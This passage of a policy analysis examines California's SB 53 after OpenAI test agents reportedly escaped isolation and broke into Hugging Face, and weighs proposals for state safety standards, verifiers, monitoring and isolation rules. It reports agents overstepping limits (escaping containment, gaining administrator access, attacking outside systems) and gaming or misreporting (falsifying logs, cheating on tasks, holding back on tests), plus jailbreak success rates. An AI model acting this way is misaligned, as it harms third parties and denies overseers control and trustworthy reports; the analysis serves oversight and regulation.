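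The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would still have a good argument that a break-in at one company by models with reduced safeguards does not show that. But the statute lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. Snow gave his answer before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, and the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could reach a different conclusion from Cal OES. The official reading is probably right, but the case against it is stronger than it sounded at the hearing.

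Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible because SB 1047's reporting rule did not require an injury, but OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53 to deal with frontier AI and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

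The state might not have learned about the July attack any sooner under a wider definition. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did. But a duty to report any loss of control that reached outside computers could have covered the German website in May, and Cal OES might then have known by June that OpenAI's agents were reaching computers outside the company.

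### Scope, detail and triage

The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* on November 10. Its writers were broadly sympathetic to SB 53. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose advice shaped the law and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step," a judgment to read with those connections in mind, but the connections also give their criticisms more weight. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

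They also treat some basic design choices as still open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should decide which incident reports need attention first. They think the choices California makes now will shape how AI risks are managed for years, both in the state and beyond it, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

On scope, Matias and Zhang argue that an "even more concerning event" than OpenAI's took place in June, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. The ranking is debatable, because the worm was a research demonstration, while Hugging Face suffered a real break-in. But models small enough to run locally probably fall below SB 53's computing threshold, and whoever released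 such a worm would probably not be a frontier developer. Lowering the revenue threshold would not help with that, and the state would need rules for people who build and run agents, a far larger group than the handful of companies SB 53 now covers.

The missing tiers suggest that the state has to decide how detailed a framework must be to count as adequate. OpenAI wrote a precise one and faces an accusation because of it, so developers now have a real incentive to keep theirs vague.

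Triage seemed a distant problem when hardly any incidents qualified for a report, but it looks closer now. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing." If companies had to report every such event, Cal OES would receive dozens of reports, perhaps from several companies at once, and many might describe an agent that strayed somewhere harmless before someone stopped it. The 2025 expert group had warned about this kind of overload. Its warning is a good reason to sort reports by severity, but a weaker reason to keep a definition that excludes all of these events.

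### The suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state has yet to prove the complaint's allegations about OpenAI's conduct.

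Bonta brought the case under two old, general laws. California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments. Public nuisance law lets the state act against someone who endangers the community, and the state argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

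The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. It also describes other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents allegedly gained administrator-level access.

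The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, but it allegedly handed over publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described only "select security incidents" in general terms. If that is accurate, the state learned the number of incidents through a formal investigation with subpoenas but did not get an account of most of them.

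Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also seeks civil penalties. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

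The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the unfair competition law allows a plaintiff to treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. But the state's choice to lead with laws that aren't about AI, a year after passing one about frontier models, is telling.

SB 53 does not require a developer to contain its models or test them safely, so the central accusation does not clearly fall under it. Two of the other accusations come closer, since SB 53 does penalize a company for departing from its framework and for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To use those provisions, the state would have to show that the internal policies OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its published framework, or that its assurances about secure testing concerned catastrophic risk as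 the law defines it. Even then, SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, and Bonta is asking for changes in how the company operates.

The suit gives defenders of SB 53 some support, because if general law already covers reckless testing, perhaps the state needs to require only disclosure, with the courts as a backup. But the suit came four months after the attack, concerns only one company, and leaves a judge to decide after the fact what adequate containment would have been. If Bonta wins, the court may end up setting a safety standard for OpenAI anyway.

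OpenAI disclosed the attack although no reporting rule clearly required it to, and its disclosures then helped the state build a case. Another developer with a similar incident might conclude that staying silent is safer. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would at least remove the disadvantage of disclosing first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

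### What better disclosure could have fixed

If SB 53 had required developers from the start to report every loss of control that reached someone else's computers, whether or not anyone was hurt, the state would have had a basis for learning about the German website, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and some of OpenAI's 80. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws oblige developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. The Legislature could also have required developers to preserve evidence and let investigators see it, in which case OpenAI could not have decided which 18 days METR and Redwood would examine. The missing risk tiers are also a disclosure problem, and an easy one, because the Attorney General could act on them under the existing law if the allegation holds up.

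If a report about escaping agents had reached Cal OES in June, the agency would have had no power to stop the tests or demand a more secure environment. It could have included the report in its January summary. Someone at the agency might have called OpenAI, and that might have helped. But SB 53 would not have required the company to change what it was doing in July.

The containment failure is the clearest case for a required level of safety. In an August 4 letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it had let an agent run without its usual safeguards and had "failed to confirm" that the supposedly isolated environment was isolated. A rule requiring developers to verify isolation before removing safeguards would have addressed this directly, but SB 53 contains nothing comparable.

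Monitoring is similar, because a duty to report begins when the developer discovers something, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim. A minimum standard for monitoring might have helped, but more disclosure would not have, because the company had not noticed the attack.

GPT-6 Astra is a useful comparison because disclosure worked in that case, at least on cyberattacks. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated the model "critical," the highest level, meaning it can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI published the rating and released the model. It may well have had adequate safeguards, and the rating alone does not show that the release was a mistake. But the decision was OpenAI's, subject only to its own framework's requirements, and a fuller system card would not have changed who made it.

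A standard would not have solved every problem either. If the state is right that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, the company might also have broken a state rule with the same content unless somebody checked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have started California on mandatory audits. An auditor inside OpenAI in May could have asked about the irregular activity while the tests were still running.

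## What does the November 2026 report recommend on standards?

The report grew out of four ideas in Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026. He gave GovOps just under two months to advise on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amending the state's AI safety laws. The amendments that the Governor of California asked about would:

- make every large frontier developer host an independent verification organization (IVO) in its labs for periodic audits and evaluations
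- subject the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file to independent verification
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking continually that it works
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported

As Kuang pointed out, the proposal revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. That bill would have required developers to undergo annual audits and be able to shut their models down. The wider definition of an incident addressed a newer problem. Cal OES had concluded in August that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

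Newsom had asked for advice on "at least" these four ideas, none of which would have had the state itself decide how safe a frontier model must be. GovOps went beyond his list by recommending minimum standards set by the state and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

The report keeps the original ideas in some form. The Governor of California's release of November 18 says that companies should report more kinds of incident and develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, listed "mandatory embedded evaluators" among the report's proposals, in a comment republished in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The governor's office chose the comments on that page because they were favorable, so they are poor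 evidence of how people received the report, but they are better evidence of its contents because several come from specialists who describe particular recommendations.

### Who wrote the report

GovOps, led by Secretary Nick Maduros, wrote the report after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich of Stanford was a senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House chief digital officer.

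The experts Newsom enlisted after the 2024 veto had about nine months to write their report. The 2026 group had two months, but it could draw on that earlier work and on that summer's incidents. The group only advised on the 2026 report, so the recommendations are GovOps's and may not match every adviser's views.

Nelson, one of the advisers, publicly accused large technology companies of "a cavalier attitude toward risk," according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Reich, another adviser, said that the cafeteria serving sandwiches to a frontier developer's employees gets more oversight than the models the company designs. His comparison understates SB 53's disclosure duties, but no state inspector checks the models against a fixed limit, as one would check the cafeteria's refrigerator.

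### From the verifier's standard to the state's

The report's largest change from the order concerns verification. Newsom had asked about checking companies' documents against "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization." That organization could have written the standards itself or approved ones from an international body or an industry group. According to AVERI, a nonprofit that works to make outside auditing of frontier AI universal, GovOps instead recommends "government-defined minimum safety and security standards," with independent bodies verifying that companies meet them.

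Under the order's version, how much a developer had to do could depend on which IVO it dealt with. The state would have influenced the standard only indirectly, through the criteria GovOps uses to recognize IVOs. Firm B, the invented company, has two employees spend one day testing whether a model will help with a biological weapon. One IVO might reject that test as far too limited, but another might accept it, especially if Firm B had chosen that IVO and was paying it. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays IVOs, so lawmakers could still create that conflict of interest.

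Suppose the state required ten outside biologists to spend ten days on the test, and prohibited release if any of them succeeded. (These numbers are invented too.) Firm B would fail whichever IVO examined it. Firm A, whose 20 biologists worked for 20 days and got nothing useful from the model, would pass.

Under SB 53, only the more careful Firm A risks a penalty. A state minimum would put Firm B at risk of one too, but the Attorney General could still pursue Firm A for cutting short its promised 30-day test, as long as developers have to follow their own frameworks. The governor's office describes the recommendations as building on existing law, so the state minimum would probably add to the companies' frameworks rather than replace them. Companies would still have a reason to avoid precise promises above the minimum.

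IVOs would lose some discretion under this arrangement, because they could not lower the minimum against which they check compliance, but they would gain a lot of compulsory business. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of them, so he evidently did not think the state's role would diminish theirs.

The object of verification also changed. Newsom asked about verifying documents, but a document can be complete and accurate even when the model it describes is dangerous. If Firm B wrote in its risk assessment that its model had given useful instructions for growing a pathogen, a verifier could confirm that this was true. That would not determine whether Firm B may release the model unless the standard also limits what the model may do.

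According to the governor's release, companies would undergo independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment." SB 53 requires much less of developers before release. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal tests, so a standard that applied only at release could have missed the problem. A standard for training could also apply before anyone knew what the finished model could do. Even if there was not yet a model worth testing, a verifier could examine how the company protected the weights and isolated its systems.

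Moving to a state minimum could also make the rules slower to change. An IVO could quickly switch from an outdated standard to another, while a government usually needs longer. How serious this is depends partly on which part of the state government writes the standards.

### Statute or regulation

The governor's release identifies who would write the standards only as "the state." The Legislature could write the requirements into a statute, as it did with SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, or give an agency the power to write them.

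Comments on the report suggest that a state agency would write the standards. Woodside described the proposal as "state authority to create mandatory minimum safety standards," which suggests that lawmakers would delegate the power to set them. Freedman expected questions about how to turn the report into "legislative action and rulemaking," the latter being the process by which an agency writes binding regulations. California agencies normally have to publish a draft regulation and accept public comments for at least 45 days before adopting it. GovOps is an obvious candidate because it already has to set up the IVO scheme, and SB 1047 would have placed its Board of Frontier Models there. The Legislature could also choose another agency or create a new one.

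If an agency sets the standards, passing a bill would not create them. Companies could spend months under a law requiring them to meet minimum standards that the agency was still drafting. Lawmakers could shorten this gap by giving the agency a deadline, or fill it by putting a few simple requirements in the statute.

Setting up the verifiers will also take time. GovOps has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for IVOs. A second new law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the September order gives GovOps until December 1, 2027 to complete the first stage of the registry. Either group could plausibly check compliance with a state minimum, so lawmakers would have to specify which one they meant. If a bill took effect early in 2027, the standards and the people qualified to check compliance with them might not be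 ready.

An agency with rulemaking power could update the standards more easily than the Legislature could, for example by replacing a test that newer models had made useless. The Department of Technology's annual advice on SB 53 takes account of technological developments and international standards (Governor of California, 2025), but an outdated definition stays in force until the Legislature passes another bill. Legislators may be wary of delegating such broad power, since they dropped a far narrower rulemaking power for the Attorney General from SB 53 in 2025.

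Bullock was encouraged that GovOps had explicitly left some design questions about IVOs to lawmakers. On a quick first read, he also praised the incident-reporting proposal, but he warned that a lot would depend on the exact wording of the legislation. SB 53's own definition of an incident was narrowed late in the process, which supports his warning.

AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority rather than wait for the ordinary legislative calendar. His existing authority would probably not let him do much on standards, because a binding minimum for private developers needs a basis in law. Governor-elect Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature to put "robust standards" into law, along with independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. He did not list the cap on recursive self-improvement, but he called the report a starting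 point that he would build on.

### Which companies would have to comply

In its release, the governor's office promises "baseline standards for all AI developers" and refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow." Read literally, these phrases would cover a five-person startup selling a homework app that runs on another company's model.

GovOps almost certainly means a narrower group than the "all AI companies" named in the November release. Newsom's office uses "AI companies" loosely. His September order refers to critical safety incidents "that AI companies are required to report," although SB 53 requires only frontier developers to report them. It also refers to safety frameworks that "frontier AI companies are required to file," although only large frontier developers have to produce one. Newsom meant the companies SB 53 already covered in both cases, and "all AI companies"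 is probably the same kind of shorthand.

The content of the proposal also fits a narrower group than all AI companies. Newsom asked for amendments to existing safety laws, and testing at every stage of training makes little sense for a startup that has never trained a model. The best evidence is that AVERI agreed with the report that heavy investment in AI research and development should make a company a "large frontier developer" even if its revenue is low. GovOps would have little reason to change that category if its main proposals applied to every AI company. Woodside also credited the report with "fixing scoping in existing state laws," which suggests that GovOps wants to adjust SB 53's categories and keep using them.

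The standards could plausibly bind either all frontier developers or only the large ones, and the second is more likely. Newsom's question about embedded verifiers was limited to large frontier developers, and a wider definition of that group matters most if the heaviest new duties fall on it. But the evidence does not rule out a mixed design, in which every frontier developer must meet the minimum and only the large ones must host evaluators. The word "all" in the release would be more accurate under that design.

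The choice would affect few companies today, because not many have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would matter to a company like Firm C, the invented developer with a frontier model, $300 million in revenue and no affiliates.

### When heavy spending counts

Firm C stays out of SB 53's upper tier because of its revenue, but revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a company's models are, especially when investors are funding the work. A laboratory can raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and use it internally for a year before it sells anything.

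Suppose the Legislature adopted the proposal AVERI reported and set the research threshold at $500 million a year, matching the existing revenue threshold. This figure is an assumption, because AVERI mentions only "significant investment." If Firm C spent $900 million of its investors' money on researchers and computing power, it would become a large frontier developer. It would take on all of the upper tier's duties and penalties, including a penalty of up to $1 million for hiding a critical safety incident. It would also have to meet the state's minimum standards on either plausible reading of their scope.

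If Firm C had instead built its model cheaply and spent only $200 million, it would remain in the lower tier. The spending test would therefore only partly address the trade groups' 2025 objection that a small company can build a model as risky as a large one's. It would apply to a small company that spends heavily, but not to one that reaches the same abilities for less money.

It also would not cover the publicly available models that University of Toronto researchers used to power a worm, if those models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. AVERI's wording suggests that a company could qualify through research spending instead of revenue, but it would presumably still need to have trained a frontier model. If so, a drug manufacturer could spend $1 billion on AI research without becoming a frontier developer.

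The proposal makes most sense in light of GovOps's concern about recursive self-improvement. A company trying to build AI systems that design their successors might use its best model for internal research instead of releasing it. It would have large research costs and perhaps very little revenue, so SB 53's revenue test could exclude it, while a spending test would probably cover it. AVERI also agreed that IVOs should make monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement their first priority, which would be very difficult if the law didn't cover the laboratories most committed to pursuing it.

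Spending is harder to measure than revenue, though. A company could buy $600 million worth of chips in one year and use them for four, and the law would have to specify whether the whole purchase counted in the first year. It would also need rules for computing power that a cloud company supplies in exchange for shares, and for engineers who split their time between research and ordinary products. A vague definition of AI research would make it easy for a company near the threshold to stay below it. Revenue can be disputed too, but companies already have to calculate it for investors and tax authorities.

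SB 1047 also used spending to decide which developers to cover, but it counted the cost of training a particular model. A company-wide test would include failed experiments, salaries and work on future models, so it would reflect a company's ambitions more accurately but be less useful for judging any one model.

### SB 53 and the proposal side by side

Only the middle column is law today.

| | SB 53 | November 2026 proposal |
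|---|---|---|
| Who sets the bar | Each large developer, in its own framework | The state, through a minimum that applies to every covered developer |
| Who is covered | All frontier developers for basic disclosures and incident reports; those with over $500 million in revenue for frameworks and most other duties | Probably large frontier developers, including some that qualify through research spending; possibly all frontier developers |
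| Who checks | The Attorney General, relying on published documents, whistleblowers and investigations; no compulsory audit | Independent verifiers, during training, development and deployment, with some evaluators working inside the labs |
| What is enforceable | The developer's own framework, and fixed duties to publish, report and avoid misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers | The state's minimum standards, and state orders to correct problems or shut down a model in an emergency |

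## What could a state standard say?

Whoever writes California's minimum standards will have to decide what kind of rule to write as well as how strict to make it. Gillian Hadfield, later one of GovOps's four advisers, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the usual kinds in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020):

- A prescriptive rule names the safeguard. The restaurant must buy a commercial refrigerator with a temperature alarm.
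- A performance-based rule names the result and leaves the method to the company. The refrigerator must stay at or below 41°F.
- A management-based rule makes the company evaluate its own risks and plan how to control them. The restaurant must work out where its food could spoil, decide what to do about it, and keep records for the inspector.

SB 53 looks like an incomplete management-based rule because no official can reject a bad plan. Under a full management-based standard, an inspector could reject a food safety plan that promises to store food "at a suitable temperature."

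### What each kind of rule needs from the regulator

A prescriptive rule is easy to check but hard to write well. If a rule requires refrigerators to have alarms, an inspector only has to look for the alarm, but the regulator must already know that alarms prevent food poisoning. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a rule that bans AI developers from using race as a variable. A developer could comply and still produce a model that discriminates, because the model can learn from zip codes, which correlate with race. The ban might even stop the developer from looking for discrimination.

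The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a strong argument against writing this year's test for bioweapons risk into a statute, but a weaker one against rules on locks, passwords and network connections, where good practice changes more slowly than the models do.

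A performance-based rule needs a numerical limit and a trustworthy way to check whether a system meets it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls the failure rate that society will accept δ, and argues that the public has to set it through regulation because engineers have no special authority to do so. In aviation, the accepted rate for the worst failures is one in a billion (10^-9). No major jurisdiction had set a rate for AI when the paper came out in April.

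Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% after about 3/p trials, so a tester needs about that many trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. Aircraft engineers avoid a billion hours of test flights by calculating from the known failure rates of parts, but nobody can yet do the same for a neural network. The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers search for questions that make the system fail, so even 3,000 trials without a failure may be weak evidence that the system will resist attack.

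Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform performance tests suit general-purpose AI. A car's AI-assisted brakes can take the same test as any other brakes, but a model that writes, programs and gives advice has no single job to test. The objection is weaker in California, because the state is mainly concerned with a few catastrophic harms. A tester can find out whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent without examining everything else it does.

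Regulators can state a principle instead of choosing a number. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers a possible principle, "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure." Such a principle would not go out of date, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as safe, and until then no company could be sure it was complying.

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end. The regulator needs to know less to write such a rule but more to apply it, because every company's plan is different and somebody has to judge each one. In some industries the plan is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites British regulations from 1992 that require safety cases for offshore installations, and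 notes that frontier AI lacks the standards that support such arguments elsewhere.

When a management-based rule fails, it is usually because the plan has become paperwork. In 2025 METR published a fill-in template for a company safety framework, based mainly on the European Union's code for general-purpose AI and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels." *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act. A regulator can confirm that a company ran its tests and completed its documents "without exercising any qualitative judgment," but this improves safety only if the regulator listed the right processes.

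### Protecting model weights

How well any of these rules would work depends on what people can measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares the efforts of governments, companies and researchers, ranks technical evaluation and verification among the weaker areas. They are weaker for some rules than for others, though, and a state could probably be most specific today about the security of model weights.

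Twelve company policies already cover the security of model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found security measures in all but one, a model framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators.

A state standard could also use the five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the best-equipped national intelligence services at level 5. The levels are performance-based because they specify which attackers must be kept out and leave the choice of defenses open. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes a company framework that refers to levels 2, 3 and 4 without specifying the measures for reaching them. The company explained that it expected those measures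 "to evolve substantially." That is a fair reason to leave the measures out of a statute, but without them an outsider has little to check.

An inspector can count the employees who are able to copy the weights, confirm that the files are encrypted, and check whether copying them requires two people's approval. Limiting how much data can leave the computers that store the weights would also slow a theft. If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the company's equipment lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief working over the network would need at least 200 days to copy them, which gives the company a good chance of noticing.

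An inspector cannot measure whether a foreign intelligence service would succeed against a company's defenses. Even if hired attackers fail to get in, an intelligence service might still succeed, and a company with no record of a theft may have had one that nobody noticed. A state could therefore require particular measures with reasonable confidence that they help, but it would have trouble certifying that a company had reached level 4 or 5.

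### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Testers can measure how a model performs on particular tasks, for example by counting the flaws it finds in a piece of software or comparing how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without its help. Deciding which score is dangerous is harder, and the developers have not settled that question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic described its thresholds in words and was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold." The company kept a list of the weapons-related abilities that concerned it but shared the list only with selected organizations.

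Scales also change quickly. In September 2025 Google DeepMind said it had sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels, the points at which it applies its strictest precautions. In April 2026 it added another type of level in certain domains. A company can revise its scale with a blog post, but a statute that had copied DeepMind's 2025 version would already be out of date.

The federal government has decided to set a threshold for models' cyber abilities. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, told national security officials to build a classified test of these abilities. Developers who volunteer to take part may have to give the government access to a model above the threshold for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of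 the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. California would have a more basic problem, because a state agency can hardly enforce a threshold that it may not see.

A state test would need to keep its questions private, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results for dozens of models, keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. The state could still publish the test's subject, method and pass mark.

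Models' own behavior makes test scores less reliable. Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and it reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but a score that is too low is more dangerous for a regulator. This can happen when testers don't know how to get the best out of a new model, or when a model recognizes a test and holds back.

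A high score is therefore good evidence of danger, but a low score is only weak evidence of safety. Today's tests can support a rule that requires stronger safeguards for models scoring above a set mark, but they are not reliable enough to exempt every model below it. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also treats the limits of current testing as a problem for US AI governance, and the standards would have to allow for those limits.

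### Conditions for release

A state could also ask, before a model is released, how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them. Gray Swan measures something close to a usable number, the chance that one such attempt will succeed in getting help with a chemical or biological weapon. Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. Under a 2% limit on the chemical test, Astra would have passed and Neon would have failed.

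The same outside organization has given this test to 54 models, so a regulator could compare their results directly. But an attacker can easily make many attempts. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance of success on each would give about a 51% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts (1 − (1 − 0.014)^50), and a 5.7% chance would give about 95%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, which raises the odds, and the developer may close the account after a few tries, which lowers them. The per-attempt success rate is useful for ranking safeguards and setting a minimum, but it does not measure the risk of an attack.

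A limit on successful attempts also doesn't account for what the attacker gets. A working recipe and a vague answer that repeats a chemistry textbook could each count as one success. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The scale, modeled on the scoring system security teams use for software flaws, grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A state could combine the two measures and forbid release while the developer knew of an unfixed jailbreak above a certain severity. The state would then have to make sure developers kept looking for jailbreaks, because a company could benefit from not knowing about them.

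Neither measure works for a developer that publishes its weights, because users can then train the model to stop refusing. The condition would have to concern what the model can do without its safeguards, so it would depend entirely on capability tests. A test score that was too low would do lasting damage, because a company cannot recall published weights.

### Monitoring agents inside the company

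Many of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased agents that companies were testing or using internally. A developer can measure how much of its agents' activity a monitoring system covers and how long a person takes to respond to an alarm. It can also test the system by planting misbehavior. If staff plant 200 forbidden actions and the system flags 190, the detection rate is 95%.

This figure covers only the kinds of misbehavior that the staff thought of planting, and nobody can directly count the real incidents that a monitor missed. Because OpenAI's agents falsified logs, a standard could still require developers to store records on a system that the agents cannot reach or edit, a simple prescriptive rule that an inspector could check in an afternoon.

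Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival that did without it could use that computing power for research. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want a common minimum standard, provided that somebody checks whether the others meet it.

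### One isolation rule, written three ways

Isolation keeps a model under test from reaching anything outside its test environment. An engineer can test this by listing the environment's connections, trying to break out, and recording whether an alarm sounds. But nobody can prove that the software has no undiscovered flaws, and a model that is good at hacking is good at finding them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards.

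Suppose California wanted a rule for tests in which the developer has deliberately reduced a model's safeguards. These three versions are invented:

- **Prescriptive:** The developer must run the test on computers with no direct or indirect connection to the internet or to the company's other systems.
- **Performance-based:** No model may reach a computer outside the test environment. Before the test, a skilled team with the same tools as the model must spend ten days trying to get out, and fail. The developer must detect any escape within 15 minutes.
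- **Management-based:** Before the test, the developer must identify the possible ways out and explain in writing why its controls are good enough, and a senior manager must approve the explanation. If anything irregular happens, the developer must stop and revise its controls before it continues.

A developer could use network diagrams, equipment settings and a tour of the cables to show that it complies with the prescriptive version. The state would have to decide how much of this evidence is enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) separates the standard a company must meet from the level of assurance, meaning how thoroughly someone checks that the company meets it. "No connection" is a strict standard, but a verifier who reads only the company's own diagram provides little assurance that the company has met it.

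This version would almost certainly have prevented the attack if OpenAI had followed it, because a model with no route to the internet cannot reach Hugging Face. It would make some tests harder to set up, since they need online software or realistic websites, which the developer would have to copy into the closed environment. A regulator worried about this burden might write a softer rule that allowed connections to approved sites through a filter. A model could then find a flaw in the filter even if the developer complied fully. The protection comes from banning all internet connections, and industry would probably press the state to relax that ban.

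Under the performance-based version, the evidence would be alarm records, the results of practice escapes, and the team's report on its attempt to break out. OpenAI would clearly have broken this rule, both by letting its models out and by failing to notice. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty without first persuading a judge what adequate containment means, as he may have to do now. But a penalty comes after the harm, and only the ten-day trial could have prevented the attack. Even then, a human team might well have missed a route that hundreds of agents found. The detection deadline might have cut the attack short if OpenAI had built a system that could meet it.

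The management-based version would produce a written argument, a manager's signature, and a record of how the company handled anything irregular. OpenAI could perhaps have written a plausible argument, since it had controls. The duty to stop would probably have mattered more, because if the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May came from the same kind of test, the company would have had to stop and fix its controls. But without a definition of "irregular," it could have decided that what it saw was minor.

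The strict prescriptive version was the most likely to prevent this incident. Disconnecting a computer is an old method that works even if nobody understands how the model thinks. Experts often warn against prescriptive rules for AI, but their warnings concern rules that depend on that understanding. A practical standard could make disconnection the default, require a written safety case for any exception, and apply the detection deadline to everyone.

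### What other governments require

None of the frontier AI laws in the EU, New York or Illinois sets a required level of safety the way 41°F does. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. They can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSIS, the European rules cover more models and more risks and harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law.

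A developer that signs the chapter must define tiers of risk, say in advance which risks it would accept, and hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. This is a stricter management-based standard than SB 53. Firm B, the invented company with the one-day test, would have needed to state its criteria before the test and could not have released a model that failed them. But Firm B would have written the criteria itself, and whether they could be very lenient depends on how firmly the European Commission reviews them.

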